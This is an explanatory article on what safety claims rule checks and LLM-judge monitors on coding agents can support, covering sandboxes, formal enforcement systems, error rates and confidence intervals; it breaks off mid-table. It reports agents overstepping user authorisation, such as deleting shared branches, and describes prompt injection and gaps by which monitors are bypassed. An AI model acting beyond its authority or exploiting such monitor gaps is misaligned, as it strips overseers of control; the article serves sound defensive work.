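# What safety claims a probabilistic AI monitor can support, compared with a rule check

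## Rule checks, model-based monitors and safety cases

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A coding agent takes a programmer's request, then edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) until it has finished the task. Some of those commands delete data or change systems that other people rely on. The agent may issue one because it misread the request, or because it is following an instruction that an attacker planted in an email or a web page. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), each step in such an attack can look ordinary while the sequence does harm.

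Developers therefore place a monitor between the agent and the systems it can affect. A monitor is any component that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can block, flag or escalate them. Typically, the language model proposes a command, and the surrounding program holds it while the monitor examines it along with some of the conversation that led to it. The program then runs the command, refuses it or asks a person, depending on the monitor's verdict. The check has to happen before the command runs because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

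A rule check is a monitor written as ordinary code that applies a fixed, exactly stated condition and gives the same verdict on the same input. A model-based monitor takes its verdict from a trained model, either a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) or an "LLM judge" (a language model prompted to judge). Developers can truthfully make quite different safety claims about the two, though they would like to say that both keep an agent safe.

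### One agent, two monitors

A coding agent can have two monitors on its shell commands: a rule check that forbids writes outside the project folder, and an LLM judge that assesses whether the user authorised the command. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a version of each, and Anthropic has published error rates for its judge. These rates are self-reported, but few other vendors offer anything as specific.

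In Claude Code, the operating system enforces the folder rule through a sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox as blocking changes to any file outside the current working directory, including changes by scripts and subprocesses that a command starts. It does so regardless of how the command is worded or why the agent issued it. However, according to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, commands can also write to a temporary directory by default and to folders the user has added. The agent's built-in file-editing tools run outside the sandbox. The sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and if it cannot start, commands run without it unless the user has changed a setting.

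A developer could instead write a rule that checks the text of the command, which is easier but much weaker. A rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push" (which sends code to a shared server) does not block "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic's permissions documentation warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files or editing inside the project, while most shell commands go on to the judge. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's own prose, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad verdict. It also does not receive the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted text. A fast first pass answers yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking.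 A second pass reasons through the case at length only if the first pass flags the command.

A model-based monitor is slower than a rule check. A rule gate like the one in *NOMOS* (2026) decides in microseconds without calling a model, whereas an LLM verifier rebuilt for comparison in the same paper added 74% to the average running time of the simulations. Developers accept the delay because nobody knows how to write the second question as a rule.

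### Why authorisation resists exact rules

One of Anthropic's logged incidents shows the difficulty. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The folder rule allows this command because it writes nothing outside the project folder. Whether the user authorised it depends on whether "old branches" meant the copies on the server or only the local ones. A rule against deleting server branches would block the command, but it would also block it for a user who asks for exactly that deletion. Adding an exception for users who ask would again require deciding what counts as asking.

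Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that better-written rules would not solve the problem. A system can confirm afterwards, with a yes or no, whether an action stayed under budget or within permitted files. It cannot do the same for whether the action matched what the user wanted, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe it later. User feedback is a poor substitute, since people judge an action partly by how it turned out. On this view, a monitor can only estimate intent, so a match with intent should never be described as "verified".

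That seems right about intent, but authorisation is somewhat easier to judge, because the user's messages are on record and people can often agree on what they permit. That agreement makes it possible to test a judge, but it is limited. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the judge took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The problem is not confined to one product, as *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) draws on 44 real-world cases in which an agent exceeded what its instructions allowed.

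Some of what a user wants can be reduced to rules, if someone states it in advance. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. Code can enforce a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient using arithmetic. It can only partly enforce "Never email personal information to a recipient who is not on the approved list", because it can look up the list, but only a fallible judge can decide what counts as personal information. Claude Code's users also choose between a rule and a judge. If a user types "don't push", the judge treats the message as a reason to block, but it has to find the message again at every check, and the message may be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic's documentation advises, "For a hard guarantee, add a deny rule instead." That guarantee covers only the forms of the command that the rule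 matches.

### Counting the errors

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its recall is one minus the miss rate. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions.

Suppose those two rates hold over 10,000 commands, of which 100 (a number invented for this example) are unauthorised. The base rate, which is the share of harmful cases among all the commands the monitor checks, is then 1%.

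| | Judge blocks | Judge allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised command | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Authorised command | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 123 | 9,877 | 10,000 |

The first row gives the miss rate (17 of 100) and the second gives the false-alarm rate (40 of 9,900). The first column gives precision, the share of blocks that were justified (83 of 123, or about two thirds). If the base rate falls to one in a thousand and the judge stays the same, it will catch about 8 of the 10 unauthorised commands in 10,000 and still block about 40 authorised ones, so only about one block in six is justified. Yet the number of unauthorised commands that get through drops from 17 to about 2.

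*Confidently Wrong* (2026) makes the same distinction for detectors of planted instructions, showing that the risk in use depends on the base rate of attacks while the miss rate does not. Precision also depends on the base rate. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one such detector had a precision of 0.893 when a tenth of its inputs were attacks. At the same operating point, its precision would be 0.070 if one input in a thousand were an attack.

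Miss and false-alarm rates are stable only if the kinds of cases within each row stay the same. A monitor's operating distribution, the mix of cases it meets in real use, may differ from the mix in a test set. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had a precision of 0.117 against plainly harmless cases and 0.039 against harder harmless cases, with attacks making up 2% of cases both times. Similarly, Anthropic's 52 actions come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, and the judge may do worse on it.

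The two rates also trade off against each other. The judge's fast first pass, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, which would mean more than 800 needless blocks in the table. Anthropic added the second pass knowing that it would let more overreaching actions through.

### Safety cases and the claims in them

Error rates alone do not show that a system is safe enough to use. To show that, engineers in several industries write a safety case, which is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites this as the standard definition and traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that readers should presume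 the system unsafe until the argument persuades them, and that the case must concern outcomes, so showing that the developer followed good practice is not enough.

A safety case has claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the coding agent, a claim might be that the judge stops most unauthorised commands, and the evidence might be the test on 52 actions. The argument then has to show that the labels were right, that the 52 actions resemble what users will meet, and that the judge in the test is the judge in the product. People tend to leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests on evidence with no argument.

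Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, distinguish deductive steps, where the supporting claims guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, where they only make it more credible. They want as many steps as possible to be deductive, and the gap openly acknowledged wherever a step can't be. They also want people to search deliberately for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false even though its evidence is sound. In the coding agent's case, one defeater is that Anthropic measured the 17% on a judge running Claude Sonnet 4.6, while its current documentation gives Claude Sonnet 5 as the default. The new judge may well be better, but the test of the old one does not show that.

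Claims about monitors take four forms, and each needs its own sort of evidence.

| Form of claim | What it asserts | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Something holds for every input that meets stated assumptions | While the sandbox is running and correctly set up, no command inside it can write outside the permitted folders. |
| Rate | Errors stay below a stated rate over a stated distribution, at a stated confidence | On commands like those in the test, the judge misses fewer than one unauthorised command in three, at 95% confidence. |
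| Effort | An attacker needs at least a stated amount of skill, time or money | A skilled attacker who cannot see the judge's prompt needs at least a week to get a data-stealing command past it. |
| Comparative | The monitor does better than a named alternative on the same cases | The judge blocks more dangerous commands than people do when they approve commands by hand. |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives direct evidence for the last of these, the comparative claim. In the experiment it reports, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the judge blocked 937 of them. However, a monitor can support a comparative claim by outperforming a weak alternative, and this judge still missed 116 of the dangerous commands.

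The effort claim in the table is invented, and there is little published evidence for claims of that form. The closest evidence is from a two-week exercise in which the safety company Apollo Research attacked the judge with synthetic cases. The judge's miss rate was 12% before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% after, but these rates can't be converted into hours of work per successful attack. Anthropic also cautions that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

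### Two kinds of uncertainty

A rate claim contains two numbers, a rate and a confidence, because a developer is uncertain about two things. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the two kinds of uncertainty with a coin. Even someone who knows that a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss. This uncertainty is aleatory, and further study cannot remove it. Someone who does not know whether the coin is fair also has epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as they see more tosses.

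Even if the judge's true miss rate were known to be exactly 17%, nobody could say whether it would catch the next unauthorised command. The miss rate expresses this aleatory uncertainty. There is also epistemic uncertainty about whether the true rate is 17%, 10% or 25%, which a confidence level describes and a larger test would reduce. Uncertainty about whether the test resembles real use is epistemic too, but the confidence level does not cover it, and more cases of the same kind would not reduce it.

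Littlewood and Rushby argue that a complex component supports only a claim about its failure rate, while a very simple one may support a claim of "perfection", meaning that it will never fail in the way that matters. If the folder rule is perfect in this sense, the next command carries no risk of a forbidden write. The uncertainty is about whether the rule is perfect, which Littlewood and Rushby also express as a probability.

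### Repeatable, correct, verifiable

A deterministic rule check gives the same verdict every time, which people often praise, but this does not make it correct or open to proof. *ToolGuardian* (2026) states that "determinism is not the same as correctness", since a wrong rule or a missing exception produces the same wrong verdict every time. In *StepShield* (2026), a perfectly repeatable monitor built on fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue behaviour by agents but also raised false alarms on 78% of harmless cases, which made it close to useless for that purpose. An LLM judge on the same task caught 95.4%, with false alarms on 5.6%.

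A monitor is verifiable if someone can establish what it will do on all the relevant inputs without testing each one, for instance by a mathematical proof about its code. A developer could freeze an LLM judge and remove the randomness from its output so that it gave verdicts as consistently as a rule, but there would still be no known way to work out from the model's billions of parameters which commands it would allow.

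Verifying a monitor shows only that it meets a written condition, which may be the wrong one. The command that deleted the shared branches complied with the folder rule, so even a proof that the sandbox enforces that rule would not have prevented the deletion. Ray therefore uses "certified" only for enforcement of a policy, assuming the facts it refers to are judged correctly, or for a bound on risk under explicit statistical assumptions.

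## What a proof about a rule check establishes

A rule check can support a universal claim because a single proof about its code can cover every input. The proof depends on assumptions about the system around the rule, most of which security researchers identified long before AI agents existed.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of these users might be hostile and able to run any program they liked. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor has to be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

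The size requirement makes a proof feasible. Anderson judged a Honeywell operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions too large to meet it. An LLM judge is also far too large. The system must also always invoke the check. The Honeywell system did not, because it suspended its memory check while doing certain work on a user's behalf. Claude Code's sandbox has trouble meeting this requirement too, since the agent's built-in file-editing tools run outside it.

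Anderson did not think testing could replace the analysis. "Tiger teams" of experts were already trying to break into military computers, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson argued that a failed attempt would have shown only that "the security state of the system is unknown".

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies can be enforced by a monitor that can only follow a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has information about the run so far and the step about to happen, but not about later steps or what the program would have done in a different run.

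Three restrictions on the policy follow. Whether the policy allows a run must depend only on that run, not on other possible runs. If the policy forbids a run so far, it must also forbid every continuation of that run, because the program might stop before correcting the violation. Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these restrictions are called safety properties, and they require that some identifiable bad thing never happens. The term is narrower than "safety" in ordinary speech.

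The folder rule is a safety property, where the bad thing is a write to a forbidden path. "The agent eventually finishes the task" is not a safety property, because any unfinished run might still finish later, so there is no point at which the monitor should step in. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid a seller. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything other than delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

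The policy "The agent's emails reveal nothing about the customer file" is unenforceable for another reason. An email reveals something about the file if a different file would have led to a different email. Checking this requires comparing two runs, and a monitor observes only one. It can only enforce a stricter rule that implies the policy, such as a ban on sending anything after reading the file. Schneider warns that stricter rules also forbid harmless runs, and for AI agents this leaves some tasks unfinished.

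Even among safety properties, there are some that a monitor cannot enforce. A violation of "nobody waits more than ten seconds" occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent it by stopping time. Monitors that can insert or suppress steps, as well as halt the program, can enforce some policies outside Schneider's class.

### The folder rule as an automaton

Schneider writes enforceable policies as security automata. An automaton has a set of states, each with a list of permitted steps. The folder rule needs only one state, here called "ok". Let F be the set of folders in which the agent may write.

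| State | Proposed action | Verdict | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ok | Anything except a write | Allow | ok |
| ok | A write to a path inside F | Allow | ok |
| ok | A write to a path outside F | Refuse | ok |

Schneider's monitor would halt the program at the last row. A coding agent's monitor usually blocks the action and lets the agent try something else. The difference doesn't matter here because both monitors prevent the write.

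No sequence of executed actions, however long, contains a write outside F. The proof is by induction on the length of the sequence. An empty sequence contains no writes, so the claim holds at length zero. Suppose it holds for all sequences of n executed actions, and take any sequence of n + 1. By supposition, the first n actions include no write outside F. The last action was executed, so the monitor must have allowed it. The monitor allows only actions that match the first two rows, and neither row covers a write outside F, so the last action is not such a write. The claim therefore holds at length n + 1, and so at every length.

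This argument makes no assumptions about the language model, its prompt or the attacker, so it covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no test can do. But it relies on three facts about the computer. Every write must reach the monitor, as a write, before it happens. The path the monitor checks must be where the data ends up, which can fail if a link inside the project folder points somewhere else. And the agent must be unable to change F or the monitor. If any of these is false, a forbidden write can go through even though the proof is mathematically valid.

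A rule that depends on history needs more states. Schneider's example, "no sending after a file has been read", has two. The first state permits both reading and sending, and reading a file moves the automaton to the second, which does not permit sending. The proof must then also show that the automaton is in the second state whenever the program has read a file.

### Following data through an agent

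That rule is too restrictive for most agents, because an assistant that had read one file could never send an email again. Information-flow control is more selective. It labels pieces of data as, for example, "secret" or "untrusted", keeps the labels attached when the data moves, and checks them before each action.

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, applied these ideas to LLM agents. CaMeL sets the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, which keeps planted instructions away from the component that chooses the tool calls. FIDES labels content by trust and confidentiality. Its policy forbids consequential actions once untrusted content has entered the agent's context, as well as sending confidential data to unauthorised destinations.

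Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a more general monitor called FORGE. It keeps a graph of every event in a session, linking each event to every later one that it might have influenced. Policies are short logical rules over this graph. One rule denies any action that sends data outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and something secret. FORGE guarantees that an action never executes if the policy denies it. This guarantee assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and that the graph records events and their dependencies faithfully. It does not cover whether the policy matches what the user meant.

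Palumbo and colleagues measured the downside using a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 25.2% |
| List of permitted tools, chosen by an LLM | 72.4% | 4.2% |
| FIDES's policy, run in FORGE | 32.2% | 1.0% |
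| FORGE's own policy | 57.3% | 0.8% |

FORGE's own policy completes more tasks because it checks each action separately, including whether the user requested the effect and where the arguments came from, so an agent that has read an untrusted web page can still act. The 32.2% is a rival team's measurement of FIDES's policy, not of FIDES itself, which has its own planner that hides some tool results from the model. Still, both proved defences completed far fewer tasks than the unproved list of tools, which already stopped most of the attacks. A developer who accepts that loss mainly gains protection against attacks that are not in the benchmark.

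In a second set of runs, where the agent was also repeatedly reminded of the user's request, between 0.2% and 0.3% of attacks succeeded against the two FORGE policies. These attacks do not contradict the guarantee, because they worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in that deployment.

### Proofs about shell commands

Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) is the system closest to the coding agent's folder rule. It runs each shell command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system), and translates them into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" and "upload". It keeps the results only if the policy permits all the actions.

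Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then issues the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second, because the report had by then inherited the inventory's label.

The team proved seven properties of its 24-rule policy in Lean, a language whose proof checker verifies every step. One is that data labelled secret never reaches a host outside the local network. The properties hold from any starting state and for sequences of any length, but they concern abstract actions, which the system translates from system calls. The team tested this translation but did not prove it correct. It generated random workflows with known data flows and compared the results, and it set another agent to attack the system. These tests exposed gaps, including a failure to track hard links (second names for the same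 file). The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions but, by Anderson's reasoning, this does not show that the gaps are gone.

On recorded agent sessions, Tether blocked all 344 attacks in its scope and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7%). Claude Code's judge, in its default configuration, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless sessions. The comparison favours Tether because the team kept only sessions in which Tether could model every action, and had already refined the policy on benchmark traces until it stopped over-blocking. Because the sessions were recorded, the test also cannot measure how many tasks an agent would have finished under the monitor.

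Seventeen of the 74 false alarms came from broad searches that happened to open secret files. Tether cannot detect whether the agent used the contents, so it must treat them as used. Schneider predicted this drawback of replacing an unenforceable policy with a stricter one.

### Leaks compared with a reference agent

An assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free hours discloses private data by design, so a strict ban on information flow would rule it out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

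Dongol's main result is the fence theorem. Every plan is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call. The proof assistant Isabelle checked this theorem, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents. In one example, the user approves use of the email tool, and a planted instruction uses up the approval to send private data. If the user approves the exact message instead, the contents no longer leak, but an attacker who can time the emails may learn whether the private data matches the approved message.

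The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker cannot observe timing. It also requires a plan to exist before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it does not cover agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, such as the coding agent in the running example. Dongol reports no loss in completed tasks and notes that a monitor that denies every call trivially satisfies relative security.

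### Whether the rule captures the harm

Each of these theorems concerns a formula, and an agent can cause harm without violating the formula. The agent that deleted the shared branches obeyed the folder rule. An agent that inserts malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit violates no rule about data flows. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the sessions in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make.

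A careful definition of security can also permit what a user would call harm. In one of Dongol's examples, a planted instruction makes the assistant send the user's calendar to someone who never asked for a meeting. The assistant still counts as relatively secure, because it would have sent the same calendar in response to a genuine request.

Developers can narrow this gap by proving consequences of a policy and comparing them with what they wanted, as Schneider recommended. Tether's seven properties serve this purpose because a person can check seven short statements more easily than 24 rules with their exceptions. Someone must still judge whether each formula matches the intention behind it, though, and users who write their own permission rules often make them too broad.

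### Whether every action passes through the check

A rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send one. Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". FORGE, for instance, does not intercept data that an agent's code writes directly to a network socket. Tether blocks some channels it cannot trace, which keeps the guarantee but prevents programs that need those channels from using them.

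Even an intercepted call can have effects that the check did not cover. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The application approves the update, but a trigger (code that the database runs automatically after a change) also creates a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, holds the changes in a reversible transaction, compares them with what the application approved, and undoes them if they differ. On 206 business tasks, it preserved every correct run and prevented every incorrect commit that the team tested. EffectMatch cannot undo a payment request already sent to an outside service, and can only stop later steps from relying on that request.

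The guarantee also applies only if the monitor in use is the one in the proof. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves its full guarantee for a configuration that keeps every block made by its data-flow check. All the experiments used another configuration, which can allow some calls that the check blocked, so the low attack rates reported come from a monitor without the full guarantee.

### Whether the facts are true

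Rules often depend on facts from outside the monitor. A rule that permits payments only to a supplier's registered account doesn't stop an attacker who can change the register. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows when a monitor can act safely even if up to k of its sources are corrupt. The monitor may act only if exactly one action is consistent with the evidence and with at most k sources being corrupt. If two or more actions are consistent, it must abstain because it cannot determine which sources are corrupt.

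The monitor needs more than 2k independent sources to recover the right value no matter which k of them are corrupt, so tolerating one corrupt source takes at least three. With two sources, it can detect a disagreement and stop. With only one, it needs a trusted record that the attacker cannot reach.

Independent sources are scarce. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions, and only about 15% were listed by three or more separate authorities, while roughly three quarters were listed by just one. None of 450 software packages had three independent records of origin, partly because two records that looked separate both came from GitHub, where an attacker could forge both with a single break-in. The theorem also assumes that the agent extracts values correctly from honest documents. If the same model reads every source, one systematic misreading can corrupt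 the values it extracts from all of them.

### When a model writes the policy or supplies the labels

A language model can safely write a proof, as one did for Sistla and colleagues, because Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step. No equivalent check exists for whether a policy matches what its author wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore describes the guarantees of current systems as "conditioned on the correctness of the supplied policy".

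*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, presents evidence that models are not yet reliable at this translation. On one benchmark, 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Such translations tend to be well formed even when they are wrong, which is dangerous because software rejects a malformed policy but enforces a well-formed wrong one exactly. The benchmark tested descriptions of planning problems, so the figures may not carry over to permission rules.

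*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) separates failures in enforcing a policy from failures in choosing one. The system it describes enforces a policy while the model generates its output. No attacks succeeded when the researchers supplied correct policies. When an LLM chooses the policy, that result depends on the LLM choosing accurately.

Labels raise the same problem. Suppose a classifier that marks secret files misses five in every hundred (an invented rate). A proof that no file marked secret leaves the machine still holds for every marked file, but the five missed files can leave without breaking any rule. The developer can claim that no marked file will leave, but can only claim that the proof covers a certain share of secret files, and has to test the classifier to estimate that share. Sistla and colleagues accept this limit when they suggest adding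 classifiers to Tether, with guarantees "modulo the classifier's correctness".

### Blocked actions and finished tasks

A proof that a monitor blocks forbidden actions does not show how useful the agent will be, because a monitor cannot make an agent finish its work. In their review, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. The monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they finished fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax".

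Palumbo and colleagues found no such penalty on a later benchmark of the same family. With FORGE enforcing the company's rules, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. The two results use different measures, since Palumbo and colleagues counted successful tasks and did not report a combined score for safety and correctness. The kind of rule probably matters too. An airline agent that breaks the airline's booking policy is likely to fail the task anyway, so blocking the action and explaining why gives it a chance to recover. Enforcing a rule unrelated to the task doesn't help the agent complete it.

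The evidence for a general verifier tax is thin because it comes from one study. In their review, Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication. They graded the certainty of their nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medical research, and seven received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Neither the 5% nor the airline's improvement can serve as a forecast, so a developer has to measure task completion with the actual rule, agent and workload.

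## What a labelled test of a monitor establishes

A proof about a rule check covers every input, while a test estimates how often a monitor fails on a particular mix of inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines the two approaches for ordinary code. In its example, a solver (software that decides logical formulas) proves that a small program behaves correctly on every input below 50, but the program may fail on inputs of 50 or more. If those inputs make up 0.57% of real traffic, the program fails on at most 0.57% of that traffic, and testers can narrow the figure further by sampling only from those inputs.

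No solver can verify an LLM judge's behaviour on part of its inputs in this way, so developers have to estimate its whole error rate from a labelled test. They collect cases, label each one as harmful or harmless, run the monitor on them and count its errors. Estimating the error rate from that count takes a short calculation and several assumptions, which cause most of the difficulty.

### From a count to an interval

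Suppose a monitor misses 9 of 52 harmful cases. The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, contains the true miss rates that are reasonably compatible with that count, in this case 8.2% to 30.3%. If the true rate were 30.3%, the monitor would miss 9 or fewer of 52 cases only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.2%, the monitor would miss 9 or more only 2.5% of the time.

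The calculation uses the binomial distribution. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of exactly i misses in n cases is C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. For k observed misses, the upper end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which the probabilities for 0 to k misses add up to 2.5%. The 95% describes the method, in that if many teams ran such tests, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. A safety claim usually needs only an upper limit, in which case a developer can use 5% instead of 2.5%. For 9 misses in 52 cases, this gives a limit of about 28%.

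The calculation is simplest when the monitor misses none of the test cases. A monitor with miss rate p catches all n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on the miss rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983. The table gives the number of independent harmful cases that a developer needs for a claim at 95% confidence.

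| Claimed miss rate | Cases needed if the monitor misses none | Cases needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These are minimum sizes, and a monitor only slightly better than the target will usually fail a test this small. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% catches all 299 cases only 22% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, it would need a true miss rate of about 0.035%. A developer who wants to claim a miss rate below 1% should plan a larger test that tolerates a few misses, and should set its size in advance.

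Many evaluations use a normal approximation instead. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data. With 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a monitor misses nothing in the test, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the miss rate is known to be exactly zero. Bowyer and colleagues also consider the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval, which is 9.4% to 29.7% for 9 of 52. A safety case can accept the slightly wider exact interval because its coverage never drops below the stated 95%.

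Claims that compare two models need more cases. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends running both models on the same cases and analysing the difference on each case. Cases that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so taking the difference cancels much of the noise.

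### Ten attempts at one scenario

Testers who need 300 harmful cases often write 30 scenarios and run each one ten times, or have a model paraphrase each ten times. If the monitor misjudges a scenario, it will probably misjudge most of the ten versions, so ten misses may reveal only one weakness. If all ten versions always get the same verdict, the 300 runs carry no more information than 30. The 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate after a perfect score is then 9.5%, not 1%.

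In most tests, outcomes within a scenario are neither fully independent nor identical. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases by dividing the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a scenario (0 if independent, 1 if identical). In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), 360 runs covered 36 facts, with ten runs per fact. Even a correlation of 0.077 gave a design effect of 1.69, so the runs were equivalent to about 213 independent ones.

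The correlation can be much higher. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge each item ten times. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Their fitted model implies that more repeats would never raise this above two. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test tripled after adjusting for questions that shared a passage, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many questions.

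Dependence between missions is not always a problem, but testers have to measure it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checked for it across 19 combinations of agent and test condition and found a largest design effect of 1.15, too small to change any conclusion. But that check looked at missions run one after another, and it might miss dependence between missions that share a scenario.

Repeating a scenario is legitimate if the claim concerns only that scenario. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact binomial interval to one fixed prompt. A model answers the prompt repeatedly, and a labeller marks each answer as harmful or harmless. Each answer is a fresh random draw, so the independence assumption holds, but the resulting limit applies only to that prompt. In one experiment, no answers were harmful and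 the interval ran from zero to about 26%, which is what 12 harmless answers give.

Harm may still be possible when the lower limit is zero, so Nazeri and colleagues add a second method that raises this limit. They search the tree of possible answers for harmful branches and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Any harmful branch they miss could only increase the total, so the sum is a lower limit that needs no confidence level. For one prompt to a small Llama model, the sum reached about 6 in 10 million. The search can prove that a model is capable of a harmful answer, but a developer who claims safety needs an upper limit, which the search does not improve. Both limits depend on the labeller's verdicts being correct.

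Developers also have to state what they counted. In Kaur's example, Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five answers to each. Four prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal, so the interval for the share of bad prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and nobody can work out the share of those that were bad because Anthropic did not publish that count.

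### The auto mode test

In Claude Code's auto mode, the LLM judge replaces most of the user's approval prompts. Anthropic published its test of the judge in March 2026. The judge's fast first stage and slower second stage receive the same prompt except for the last instruction. The prompt includes more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as disabling logs or sending internal data to outsiders. Users who edit these rules are running a somewhat different judge from the one Anthropic tested.

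The judge blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The second stage can therefore remove false alarms but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. The last column of the table gives exact binomial intervals for Anthropic's published rates.

| Test set | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
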